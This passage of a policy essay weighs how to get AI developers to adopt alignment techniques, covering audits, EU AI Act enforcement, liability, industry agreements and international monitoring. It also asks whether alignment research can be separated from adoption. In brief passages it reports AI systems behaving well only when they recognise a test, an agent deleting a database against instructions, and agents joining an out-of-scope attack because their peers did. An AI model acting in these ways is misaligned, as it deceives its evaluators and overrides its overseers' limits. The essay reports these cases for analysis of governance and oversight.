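An audit can inform customers as well as developers. In the earlier example of two assistants, if a trusted auditor could tell them apart, the aligned one would earn its developer $30 a month and the unaligned one $20. Developers would then have a reason to sell the aligned one, provided the audit cost less than $10 per customer per month.

A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and this is a problem for auditors as much as for anyone else. But an auditor inside the company can look at training records and internal monitoring as well as the model's answers. Governments could make such audits compulsory, as Guest and colleagues point out. A developer with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer for one.

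Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date. The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers the most capable models, refers instead to the state of the art. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least that, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If one developer proves that a new safeguard works, its rivals may therefore have to match it. That gives a leading company a commercial reason to prove it, much as in Amodei's "Race to the Top", but backed by a regulator. Signatories can also use a cheaper method if they can show that it is at least as safe, which should help keep the alignment tax down.

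### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission to build or release a risky model. Guest and colleagues expect a government's interests to be closer to society's than a developer's are, partly because the government gains less from any particular release. A licence that requires the technique addresses rivalry as well as harm to outsiders, because both developers have to use it and neither loses business to the other by doing so.

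A licensing requirement also works on a developer that doesn't believe in the danger and would refuse a voluntary agreement, because it applies whether or not the developer agrees with it.

Licensing depends on the regulator's judgment. A regulator that overestimates a modest improvement in alignment could approve a system it should have blocked, and so lead society into the dangerous valley. A national licence also leaves foreign rivals free to skip the technique, unless they want to sell in the country that requires it.

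Guest and colleagues also suggest a windfall clause, which reduces the prize instead. A company that signs one promises to give away its profits above some very high level. If the clause took 80% of the $2 billion at stake, the gain from skipping would fall to −$0.1 billion. In practice it would take nothing from a sum that small, so it could influence only contests for enormous profits, where developers are also most tempted to cut corners.

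### Liability and insurance

Liability makes the developer pay for harm to other people. In the table, a developer that bears $120 billion of the damage uses the technique even though its rival doesn't. But a company worth $60 billion can't pay $120 billion, so raising its liability above $60 billion has no effect on its decision.

Compulsory insurance could partly overcome this problem. If the developer had to insure itself for the full $120 billion, reducing the risk by three percentage points would lower a fair annual premium by $3.6 billion, assuming the risk is annual. The saving would appear in this year's accounts even if no disaster ever happened. However, the insurer would have to estimate the risk without a history of similar disasters, and no insurer could cover the $1,000 billion that society would lose.

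Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts hearing cases about smaller AI accidents also charge developers for risks too large to insure. If an AI system caused $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the court would add punitive damages of about $1 billion, which is the larger loss multiplied by its probability. The developer could pay that sum and would know in advance that it might have to. The weak point is the probability estimate, because opposing expert witnesses could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

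Liability can also change what deployers buy. If the business in the earlier example had to pay for all the damage its agent caused, it would pay up to $40 more per task, instead of $18, for a better-aligned agent. That would be enough to cover a safeguard that costs $30.

### Government purchasing

A government can reward alignment by buying only aligned systems. If it offered each developer a contract worth $2 billion in profit that required using the technique, the gain from skipping it would fall from $1.5 billion to −$0.5 billion. This would require no new law, and a government, as a large customer, can demand evidence that a small business could never get. If the government published that evidence, other customers would benefit too.

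Government purchasing can influence only companies that want the contract, and it promotes the use of aligned systems only if the government wants the kind of alignment that protects other people. The Department of Defense used its power as a customer to resist Anthropic's restrictions, which suggests that purchasing has a strong influence but that the buyer decides whether it supports or weakens such protections.

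### What the law requires now

A law can require a developer to make a system safer, or only to disclose its faults and let someone check it. A developer that has to disclose a fault may still release the system without fixing it. Most existing rules require only disclosure and checking, and the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring safer systems.

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content for every general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. None of these requirements makes a model better aligned. *Article 55* adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models (including with adversarial testing), "assess and mitigate" systemic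 risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The duty to mitigate requires developers to do more than disclose risks, but it doesn't quite require them to align their models. It covers the risk of loss of control, for example, but a developer could reduce that risk by keeping a misaligned model in a better sandbox. The duty also extends to risks that arise during development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. It is therefore unclear how far the duty would apply to something like the research model that got onto the internet at OpenAI in September.

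Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must define measurable levels of acceptable risk in advance and release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. This makes it harder to relax a standard just before a launch, but signatories choose the levels themselves, so a company can start with lax ones. A company can also revise its framework later if it records how and why, so the Code might also have allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge. The public would often see little of this, because signatories only have to publish summaries in limited circumstances.

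CSET leaves open whether the Code will have much effect outside Europe. A wider effect is more likely because training is so expensive that developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each jurisdiction. But developers can also decline to sign the Code and comply with the Act in their own way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta signed nothing, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

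The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can fine a company for refusing to supply information alone. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

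For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, the same amount the developer in the example gains by skipping the technique. The fine would only cancel that gain, and only if the company were certain to be caught. Losing the European market would probably hurt more. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

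Such evaluations take skilled people, and the unit responsible for them had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes some outside help for the unit, including a panel of 60 independent experts, a tool for whistleblowers and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its developer. The reporting channel could be especially useful because these companies may notice faults they can't correct themselves.

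The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. In some, it asked developers about their models' safety, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. In others, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Whether penalties follow depends partly on politics. Soares reports that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

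The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses would put more pressure on deployers, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Illinois has an audit law for frontier AI, which the law firm Morrison Foerster discusses in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit makes it harder for a developer to hide misalignment, but doesn't by itself oblige the developer to correct it.

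The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Meta had earlier declined to sign the EU's Code, which is also voluntary but gives a regulator commitments it can hold a company to. The two documents differ in many other ways, but Meta's choices fit the suspicion that companies are more willing to make promises nobody can enforce.

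### Agreements between companies

An agreement can remove rivalry without a regulator. It has to bind both developers, because a developer free to skip the technique would still gain $1.5 billion by doing so, even if its rival were bound. Karnofsky suggests that companies could share safety research, own stakes in each other or merge. If each company owned part of the other, it would lose less when the other launched first. He notes that competition law could be an obstacle, because an agreement to slow down can look like an agreement to restrict supply, and customers might well pay more as a result.

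Some people inside the industry have offered to slow down if others do. Employees of AI companies took this position in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The rest of the proposal depends on other companies and governments.

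The unconditional part is therefore an audit, which loses a company relatively little business, while the slowdown, which could lose it a great deal, is conditional. This division makes sense if the $2 billion in the example is the main obstacle. Anthropic has since gone further by delaying its next model on its own. The evaluators could also make a slowdown easier to agree on, because each company would have some way of knowing whether the others were keeping to it.

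A conditional offer still needs enough companies to accept. If five companies each have an 80% chance of agreeing and decide independently, there is only a 33% chance that all five agree, but a 74% chance that at least four do. An offer that requires most of the leading companies is therefore much more likely to take effect than one that requires them all, but it leaves the signatories exposed to competition from any company that stays out. How much that matters depends on whether that company is close behind or a year behind.

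### Karnofsky's measures

Karnofsky's measures for the deployment problem include alignment research and agreements to avoid races, but he also considers what to do about developers who never agree. He thinks ordinary commercial incentives won't produce most of these measures.

He calls one of these measures threat assessment. Researchers would look for and demonstrate dangerous tendencies in AI systems, for example by deliberately training a model to behave dangerously while keeping it too weak to do much harm. A convincing demonstration could persuade a developer to slow down when it currently sees no reason to. If the research found little danger, cautious developers could move faster. The obstacle here is ignorance of how dangerous the systems are. Of the measures on his list, threat assessment most directly addresses his own doubt about whether developers want to slow down at all.

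Another option is to share information selectively. Karnofsky would spread safety techniques widely, share evidence of what dangerous systems can do more selectively, and keep the weights of powerful models secret. A company that steals a model can compete without spending years building one or taking any of the original developer's precautions. Good security therefore protects a careful developer's lead, which gives the developer more time to be careful. Selective sharing is difficult because information about how to make AI safe often overlaps with information about how to make it powerful.

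The third is worldwide monitoring. In Karnofsky's account, researchers first develop tests for dangerous systems, and leading companies promise not to build or release systems that fail them. Employees and investors press newer companies to promise the same, and governments later turn the promises into regulations and treaties. He imagines an international agency, named after the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that tracks the most powerful projects and advises governments when to stop one.

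He argues partly from history. The United States already watches for signs that other countries are developing nuclear weapons, without asking their permission, and governments have suppressed dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He also mentions the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. Similarly, countries could let each other monitor how their AI chips are used, or even switch the chips off.

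The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest for training, which needs large data centres that are hard to hide, much as making a warhead needs fissile material. It is weaker after training, because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, unlike a warhead. Countries gave up ozone-destroying chemicals when substitutes were available. An aligned system with a low alignment tax would be a similar substitute, so technical research could make a treaty easier to reach.

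Guest and colleagues also warn that arguing for such agreements by presenting AI mainly as a weapon may lead governments to ask who will have it first rather than whether it is safe, because governments often treat national security as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Promises to share the benefits of AI, or to keep it out of certain military uses, might reduce the pressure to race.

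### Defending against systems that nobody aligned

In Karnofsky's remaining measure, defensive deployment, cautious developers release powerful systems once they are confident the systems are safe, then use them to limit what dangerous ones can do. This doesn't require a reluctant developer to change its mind. Safe systems could find and repair security holes before a misaligned system exploits them, watch for dangerous projects, and speed up alignment research. They would also compete with misaligned systems for money and human allies, making it harder for those systems to gain influence.

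For this to work, cautious developers and governments must together be strong enough to contain everyone else. If they fall behind, Karnofsky thinks governments might have to stop dangerous projects with cyberattacks or the threat of military force, perhaps using technology that safe AI systems developed for them.

The obvious objection is that this concentrates power. Anyone who can shut down every dangerous AI project can also shut down a harmless rival, and may call the rival dangerous to justify it. Alignment doesn't prevent this, because an aligned system does what its principal wants. Guest and colleagues raise a similar concern about limiting access to large computing clusters, which would reduce the number of developers able to release a dangerous system but give the remaining ones more power.

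Karnofsky accepts some of this. He wants the technology to end up safe and widely available, with the same governments in charge as before, and he expects some people and governments to try to seize power with advanced AI even after the danger of misalignment has passed. Keeping the international agency separate from the companies would also prevent a developer from judging its rivals. But he says little about how to prevent misuse of aligned systems, and calls the subject relatively unexplored.

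The objection is weaker if defence doesn't need a single dominant defender. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises the AI Futures Project's scenario for assuming that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly the same. If those capabilities grow too, hospitals, banks and small countries might be able to defend themselves with good AI systems that aren't the best, and no one would have to contain everyone else.

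The answer depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders might have the advantage in software, since one repair can protect millions of computers, but attackers might have it with biological weapons, because vaccinating a population takes much longer than infecting it. Where attackers have the advantage, spreading defences widely isn't enough, and the case for monitoring and restriction is stronger despite the danger to political freedom.

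### Models that anyone can download

People who download a model's published weights can remove its safeguards. Licences, audits and contracts can influence what a developer does before it publishes the weights, but they have much less influence over anyone afterwards. The European Commission can ask a developer to recall a model, but the developer can't recall copies on other people's computers.

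Adoption will therefore probably never be universal while powerful models are openly available. If 10,000 organisations each ran a copy of a model and one in 1,000 removed the safeguards, about ten copies would be running without them. This hardly matters for a fault such as sycophancy, because the harm is roughly proportional to the number of people who use the faulty version. But if the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, ten copies without safeguards may be as bad as 10,000.

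Removing a safeguard doesn't necessarily make a model misaligned in the minimal sense. Someone who stops a model from refusing requests makes it more obedient to its new user, so the main danger is misuse. Hardly anyone would want to remove a safeguard against hidden goals, although someone could damage it by accident while training the model for another purpose. Partial adoption therefore protects better against systems with goals of their own than against people with bad intentions.

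Guest and colleagues recommend limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models, along with measures to make society more resilient to misuse. EU law is milder. Like the AI Act, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* exempts openly licensed models from transparency rules unless they pose systemic risk, and its safety section applies to every model that does. A developer can therefore publish the weights of a very capable model in Europe, but only if it is prepared to argue that the risk is acceptable when anyone can obtain them.

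Limits on publication would make it harder for independent researchers to study powerful models and would leave users more dependent on a few companies. A compromise would be to delay publication until defenders have had systems of similar ability for some months. Defenders could repair security holes in that time, but the delay would help much less with weapons against which there is no quick defence.

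## Can the two problems be separated at all?

Licences, audits, liability and agreements are meant to get people to use a technique that is assumed to work. That makes sense if inventing the technique and getting it used are separate problems, but several writers doubt that they are. Some think each problem changes the other, and some think nobody can say whether a technique works without first asking who will use it and for what.

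### The case for separating them

Rohin Shah, who commented on Christiano's diagram, defended the separation in December 2020. He agreed that aligning one system with one person doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but thought this task worth isolating because it is an unusually well-defined technical problem. Someone trains a system and wants to be sure it isn't trying to hurt them. Researchers can work on that in advance, without predicting what governments will do or how public attitudes to AI will change.

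Shah added that a solution would help with the wider problems. For example, people who want AI to treat many users fairly would benefit from a way to build a system that aims at fairness as humans understand it. He expected governments, courts, police and competition law to handle most of the rest better than technical research could. His skills were technical, so he did technical work and supported other people's work on governance.

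This argument is about dividing labour, so it doesn't require the problems to be unrelated. Vaccine researchers, for example, can work without knowing how each country will organise its clinics. Shah's confidence in existing institutions is less convincing, because the EU's enforcement unit is small and competition law might hinder an agreement to slow down.

### Engineers already affect adoption

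A vaccine that must be stored at −70°C will reach fewer people than one that keeps in an ordinary refrigerator, so a chemist who makes a vaccine more stable is also working on distribution. Similarly, engineers who reduce a technique's alignment tax make developers more likely to use it. Shah's division can still hold, because researchers don't need to follow politics to know that a lower alignment tax is better.

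Technical researchers may need to consider adoption when they choose between low cost and strong protection. Suppose one technique would remove 90% of a risk but add 30% to computing costs, while another would remove 50% and add 5%. If developers will accept an increase of at most 10%, they will use only the cheaper technique. If a law might force them to use the stronger one, developing it is the better project only if the chance of such a law is above about 56%, because 56% of 90 is about 50. Both projects are pure engineering, but the choice between them depends on a political forecast. The best reply is that a whole field doesn't have to choose as a single researcher does, because different teams can develop both techniques and someone else can do the forecasting.

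Public funders have a related difficulty if they follow the advice of Guest and colleagues to favour work that mainly reduces large risks. This includes training systems not to seek more power than they need, and detecting when a system starts behaving in a new way. But when no law requires a technique, developers adopt it because it is useful, as they did with RLHF. The projects that most need public money will therefore often produce techniques that developers have little commercial reason to use, so a funder who follows this advice should also ask who will use the result.

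### Critch's argument

Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on the people who receive it. A system that obeys its user can help that user write the code for a dangerous AI. Tools for understanding a model's internal workings also help its developer build the next one faster. Even a truthful system can answer questions from someone building something unsafe. Critch wants researchers to work out explicitly how companies, governments and others will use their results, but admits he has no simple method for doing so.

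Someone could accept all of this and still work on making AI obedient without thinking much about politics. If AI that nobody can control is a far bigger danger than AI controlled by people who want to do harm, research on control helps on balance. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, 20 end in disaster because AI systems ignore what their users intend, and 4 because the systems obey someone who wants to do harm. A technique that halves the disasters from disobedience and doubles those from obedience leaves 18 disasters instead of 24. If the figures were 4 and 20, the same technique would raise the total from 24 to 42.

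So this reply works only for someone who already has a view about which danger is greater. That view is partly a judgement about society, including how many people would misuse AI and what stops them. But it is much rougher than the judgement Critch asks for, and a researcher could reasonably adopt the view of someone who studies the question.

Critch also rejects the division of research into work that makes AI safer and work that makes it more powerful. Whenever researchers find a way to get AI to do what people want, companies use it to release products sooner, so he thinks alignment research almost always brings more powerful AI nearer. He doesn't think this is always bad. He was glad that the public got GPT-4 quickly, and he thinks a long delay could let computing power pile up until an advance in AI suddenly puts all of it to use.

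### The relative progress problem

Guest and colleagues worry about the same acceleration, but they focus on whether safeguards, including alignment, laws and society's defences, keep up. The relative progress problem can arise when companies put a technique to use, as well as when researchers share their findings.

One reason is that RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, so people were probably willing to pay more for it, which gave OpenAI more to spend on its next models. Success also attracts rivals. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and put far more effort into its own AI products. A more useful system can also speed up its developer's research.

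Alignment research can advance capabilities even when it doesn't help sell a product. For instance, research on how models work internally inspired a design that lets them handle longer texts. Some researchers may describe ordinary capabilities work as safety research to get funding, which is easiest when a large programme has vague aims. Warnings about powerful AI can also make people want to build it, and worries about AI risk were part of the reason for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Guest and colleagues suspect that accidental insights and warnings now make little difference, because so many people are already trying to build more capable AI.

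The effect of money grows with adoption because an unused technique earns nothing. Suppose a technique advances society's safeguards by six months, but income from products using it brings a dangerous capability nine months closer. Society then has three months less to prepare than if the technique had stayed in the laboratory. A law that advanced the safeguards by another six months would turn that three-month loss into a three-month gain. Nobody can measure these quantities well, so it is hard to say which real techniques have done more harm than good in this way.

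One could reply that the balance matters less today than it will later, when researchers know what dangerous systems look like and have better AI to help them. Guest and colleagues answer that even if this is right, the balance will matter at some point. They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if its supporters guard against these effects.

### The bad principal problem

A developer's chatbot may refuse to help a customer make a weapon because it is aligned with the developer. In such cases, better alignment reduces misuse. The bad principal problem arises only when the principal intends harm, as when the developer wants the weapon or a government uses its own system for mass surveillance.

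In one respect this problem is worse than the dangerous valley, where society is mostly safe again once alignment is good enough. With a bad principal, no level of alignment makes society safe, because every improvement makes the system more dependable for the person misusing it.

Guest and colleagues mostly discuss malicious principals, but they note that misuse could also include the actions of a principal who is trying to behave ethically and is mistaken about how. On that definition, a well-meaning government can also misuse AI, and keeping AI away from malicious people would solve only part of the problem.

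Their remedies are to keep powerful systems out of malicious hands, punish misuse, and make society harder to attack. None of these involves a better alignment technique, which seems to support Shah's division of labour. But engineers still have to build a system that puts somebody's instructions first. The speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that aligning systems with either developers or users doesn't solve the problem. The first could concentrate power to an extreme degree, and the second could lead to something like anarchy, although society might adapt its norms if the change were smooth enough. Developers can mix the two, as most chatbot companies do, but choosing the mixture is a decision about power as well as a technical one.

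### One person and one system

Shah's crisp problem involves one person and one AI system. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) starts instead from delegation, in which people hand over tasks to AI. One person delegating to one system is the simplest case, and the others involve several people, several systems, or both.

Successful delegation is a broader idea than alignment, and it covers situations where alignment has no obvious meaning. Suppose two tenants share an AI system that controls the heating, and one wants 18°C while the other wants 22°C. The system can't do what both of them want, but they can still delegate to it successfully, for example by agreeing on a rule for it to follow and a way to change that rule.

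Critch and Krueger argue that the simplest case, in which one person delegates a task to one system, won't last. Other people will copy it, and many similar systems will soon be affecting each other. If AI becomes powerful enough to threaten human survival, many groups will also demand a say in how it is run, and they are unlikely to accept a system that answers to a single overseer.

They list five ways in which people could end up releasing an AI system that humanity can't survive.

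- Several developers fail to coordinate.
- The developer doesn't realise how powerful the system is.
- The developer doesn't realise that it is misaligned.
- A system that people know to be dangerous gets released without anyone choosing to release it.
- Somebody releases such a system on purpose.

Better tests could prevent a developer from misjudging a system's power or alignment. They would help much less in the other cases, where people may already know of the danger.

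Shah could accept this list, because he never claimed that technical alignment was enough. Critch and Krueger agree with him that research might begin with one person and one system, and 12 of their 29 research directions concern that case. They disagree more clearly about who should work on the rest. Shah leaves most of it to existing institutions, while Critch and Krueger propose technical research on it. One of their directions is to let several parties share control over whether a system runs, which they argue would give rival groups less reason to race.

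Adoption can be a technical problem too. Two companies that distrust each other might merge their projects if neither could run the resulting system alone. Engineers would have to build this shared control, but its purpose would be to end a race that keeps both companies from using alignment techniques. People who equate adoption with governance may overlook such tools.

Critch's warning about side effects also appears in this earlier work, which discusses how each research direction might do harm. Critch and Krueger write that including only research without possible harms would have resulted in "a very empty document".

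### Six problems with one name

Alignment is hard to separate from adoption if the word has no settled meaning. In *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, Grietzer (2024) finds at least six problems that people call "alignment": preventing AI from taking over, making its reasoning intelligible, making it solve problems as specified, protecting human agency, teaching AI human values, and making sure its long-term effects on society are good.

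Because of this confusion, people can judge the same work differently. When a company makes its model more reliable at specified tasks, many AI researchers would call this progress on alignment, while people who worry about an AI takeover may dismiss it as ordinary product development presented as safety.

Grietzer also argues against content indifference, the assumption that engineers can find a general method for giving AI goals and leave others to choose the goals. A goal may be easy to convey with one training method and very hard with another. For example, people who rate single answers can teach a model to be polite, but they would struggle to teach it not to make users dependent, because dependence may take months to appear. A company that trains only on such ratings has partly chosen its model's values without discussing them.

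If this is common, it is a serious problem for Shah's division, because governance researchers then can't choose freely among goals after the engineers have finished. But Grietzer claims only that it is as plausible as the alternative, and gives no measurements. Grietzer also separates safety engineering from reform of the institutions that develop, use and govern AI, and calls the two complementary. A commenter on the essay defended the broad word by comparing it to "ethics", which covers many different questions and is still useful. Grietzer's examples are a good reason to specify which problem one means, but they don't show that engineers and institutions have the same job.

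LaCroix brings governance further into the definition of alignment. He compares AI to an employee or agent who acts for someone else, and traces misalignment to three sources. A system's formal objective may be a poor substitute for the real one, people may be unable to see or check what the system does, or the system may serve some people at the expense of others. Fixing one of these problems doesn't guarantee progress on the others.

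He uses predictive policing as an example. A program meant to reduce crime learns from arrest records, which reflect where the police have been more than where crimes happen. It sends officers back to the same districts, where they make more arrests, producing more of the same data. Engineers might find a better measure of crime, but residents would still be unable to inspect the program, and perhaps nobody would have asked them whether they wanted it.

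LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, though he says his view complements technical work instead of replacing it. He criticizes the division between the technical question of how to give AI values and the moral question of which values to give it, which is different from Shah's division. He thinks both questions concern the choice of objective and leave out information and power. Someone who works on adoption could agree, since audits and rules about who decides are already part of that work.

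He also argues that nobody can measure how misaligned a system is with a complex goal, because anyone who could would use the measurement to give the system a better objective. This seems too strong as an objection to technical work. Engineers can't put a number on how well an agent serves a company's interests, but they can tell that it deleted a database after someone told it not to.

LaCroix gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that was comparatively easy to align. It has a narrow goal that scientists can define precisely, and few people have a direct stake in it. He expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, more widely used, and important to more kinds of people. If he is right, the two problems are much easier to separate for AlphaFold than for a general chatbot. Wide adoption could then reopen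 a technical problem that engineers thought they had solved.

### From one agent to many

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that alignment "does not compose", meaning that individually aligned systems may not be aligned as a group, and cites four studies.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Agents that count as aligned if they follow their own default opinion | Conformity can push a whole population towards the opposite opinion |
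| Shen and colleagues | Single agents and organisations of agents, built from models trained to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude | The organisations met business goals better but did worse on ethical criteria |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Agents with a shared goal that could talk privately | Some pursued conflicting goals, and the group performed worse |
| Bajaj and colleagues | The same models and prompts, with the agents acting in a different order | The order alone could substantially change the group's decision |

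Großmann concedes that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. And in Nakamura and colleagues' study, agents that discussed working against the group didn't always do so. The studies therefore show that today's safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, but not what would happen with agents that were aligned in every respect.

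Suppose 100 agents work together. The first breaks the rules unprompted, the second does so once it has seen one agent do it, the third once it has seen two, and so on. If engineers test each agent alone, 99 behave well, but when the agents work together, all 100 break the rules. If the second agent needed to see two offenders instead of one, only the first agent would break the rules, even though the individual tests would give the same results.

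Großmann quotes something similar from METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. An agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue, partly because its peers were doing it.

Most people would say an agent that breaks rules because others do was never well aligned. On that view, the attack and the example show that engineers should test agents in groups, which is still technical work on individual systems. This reply accounts for much of Großmann's evidence, but not for cases where every agent does what its principal wants and the harm comes from their combined actions, as with the trading systems that all sell at once.

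Shah would presumably leave such cases to institutions, and some institutions already deal with them. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast, whatever caused the fall. Großmann thinks institutions may not cope so well elsewhere, because many of them depend on actions taking time, effort or money. A public office that invites comments on a plan can read them all because writing one takes effort. If thousands of people each ask an aligned assistant to write a good comment, no assistant has done anything wrong, but the office can't read them all.

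One response is to make alignment a property of the whole group. Großmann objects that the problem then returns at the next level, when the group deals with other groups, customers and governments. He is right that no single certificate can cover all these levels. But a technique can be worth using even if it solves the problem at only one level, and he accepts that alignment remains an important way to control risk.

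### Dividing the work and putting it in order

Most of these objections don't undermine Shah's distinction as a way to divide work. A researcher can improve a test for hidden goals without knowing who will require it, and a lawyer can draft an audit law without being able to write the test. The distinction also helps diagnose failures. If a developer had a working technique and didn't use it, inventing another may not help unless the new one costs less.

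The distinction is more misleading when it is treated as a sequence, in which researchers solve alignment and everyone else then arranges for its use. Großmann finds this assumption in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. The statement calls for people to stop developing AI until they have solved the alignment problem, though it doesn't claim that nothing would remain to be done afterwards. Still, Großmann warns that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay other measures that people already need.

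Working on both problems at once saves time. If a technique takes four years to develop and a law requiring good techniques takes three years to pass and enforce, doing one after the other takes seven years, while doing them together takes four. If dangerous systems arrive in five years, both will be finished in time only if the work is done together.

Adoption also changes what the technical work has to achieve. Suppose society can tolerate *F* serious failures a year and people use a system *N* times a year. The system then has to fail less often than

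*F*/*N*

of the time. If *F* is 10, one failure in 10,000 uses is good enough for a trial with 100,000 uses. A product that people use 10 billion times needs a rate of one in a billion. Researchers therefore can't say whether a technique works well enough until they know roughly how many people will use it and for what.

Großmann points out that wide use of AI may also change the values by which people judge it, for instance by making them more willing to let AI act on its own. A system aligned with what people wanted before its launch might then help to change what they want.

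Some adoption work has to wait for technical work, since no regulator can require an alignment technique that doesn't exist. But governments can hire inspectors, obtain access to companies' records and decide who pays for damage before anyone knows which technique will work.
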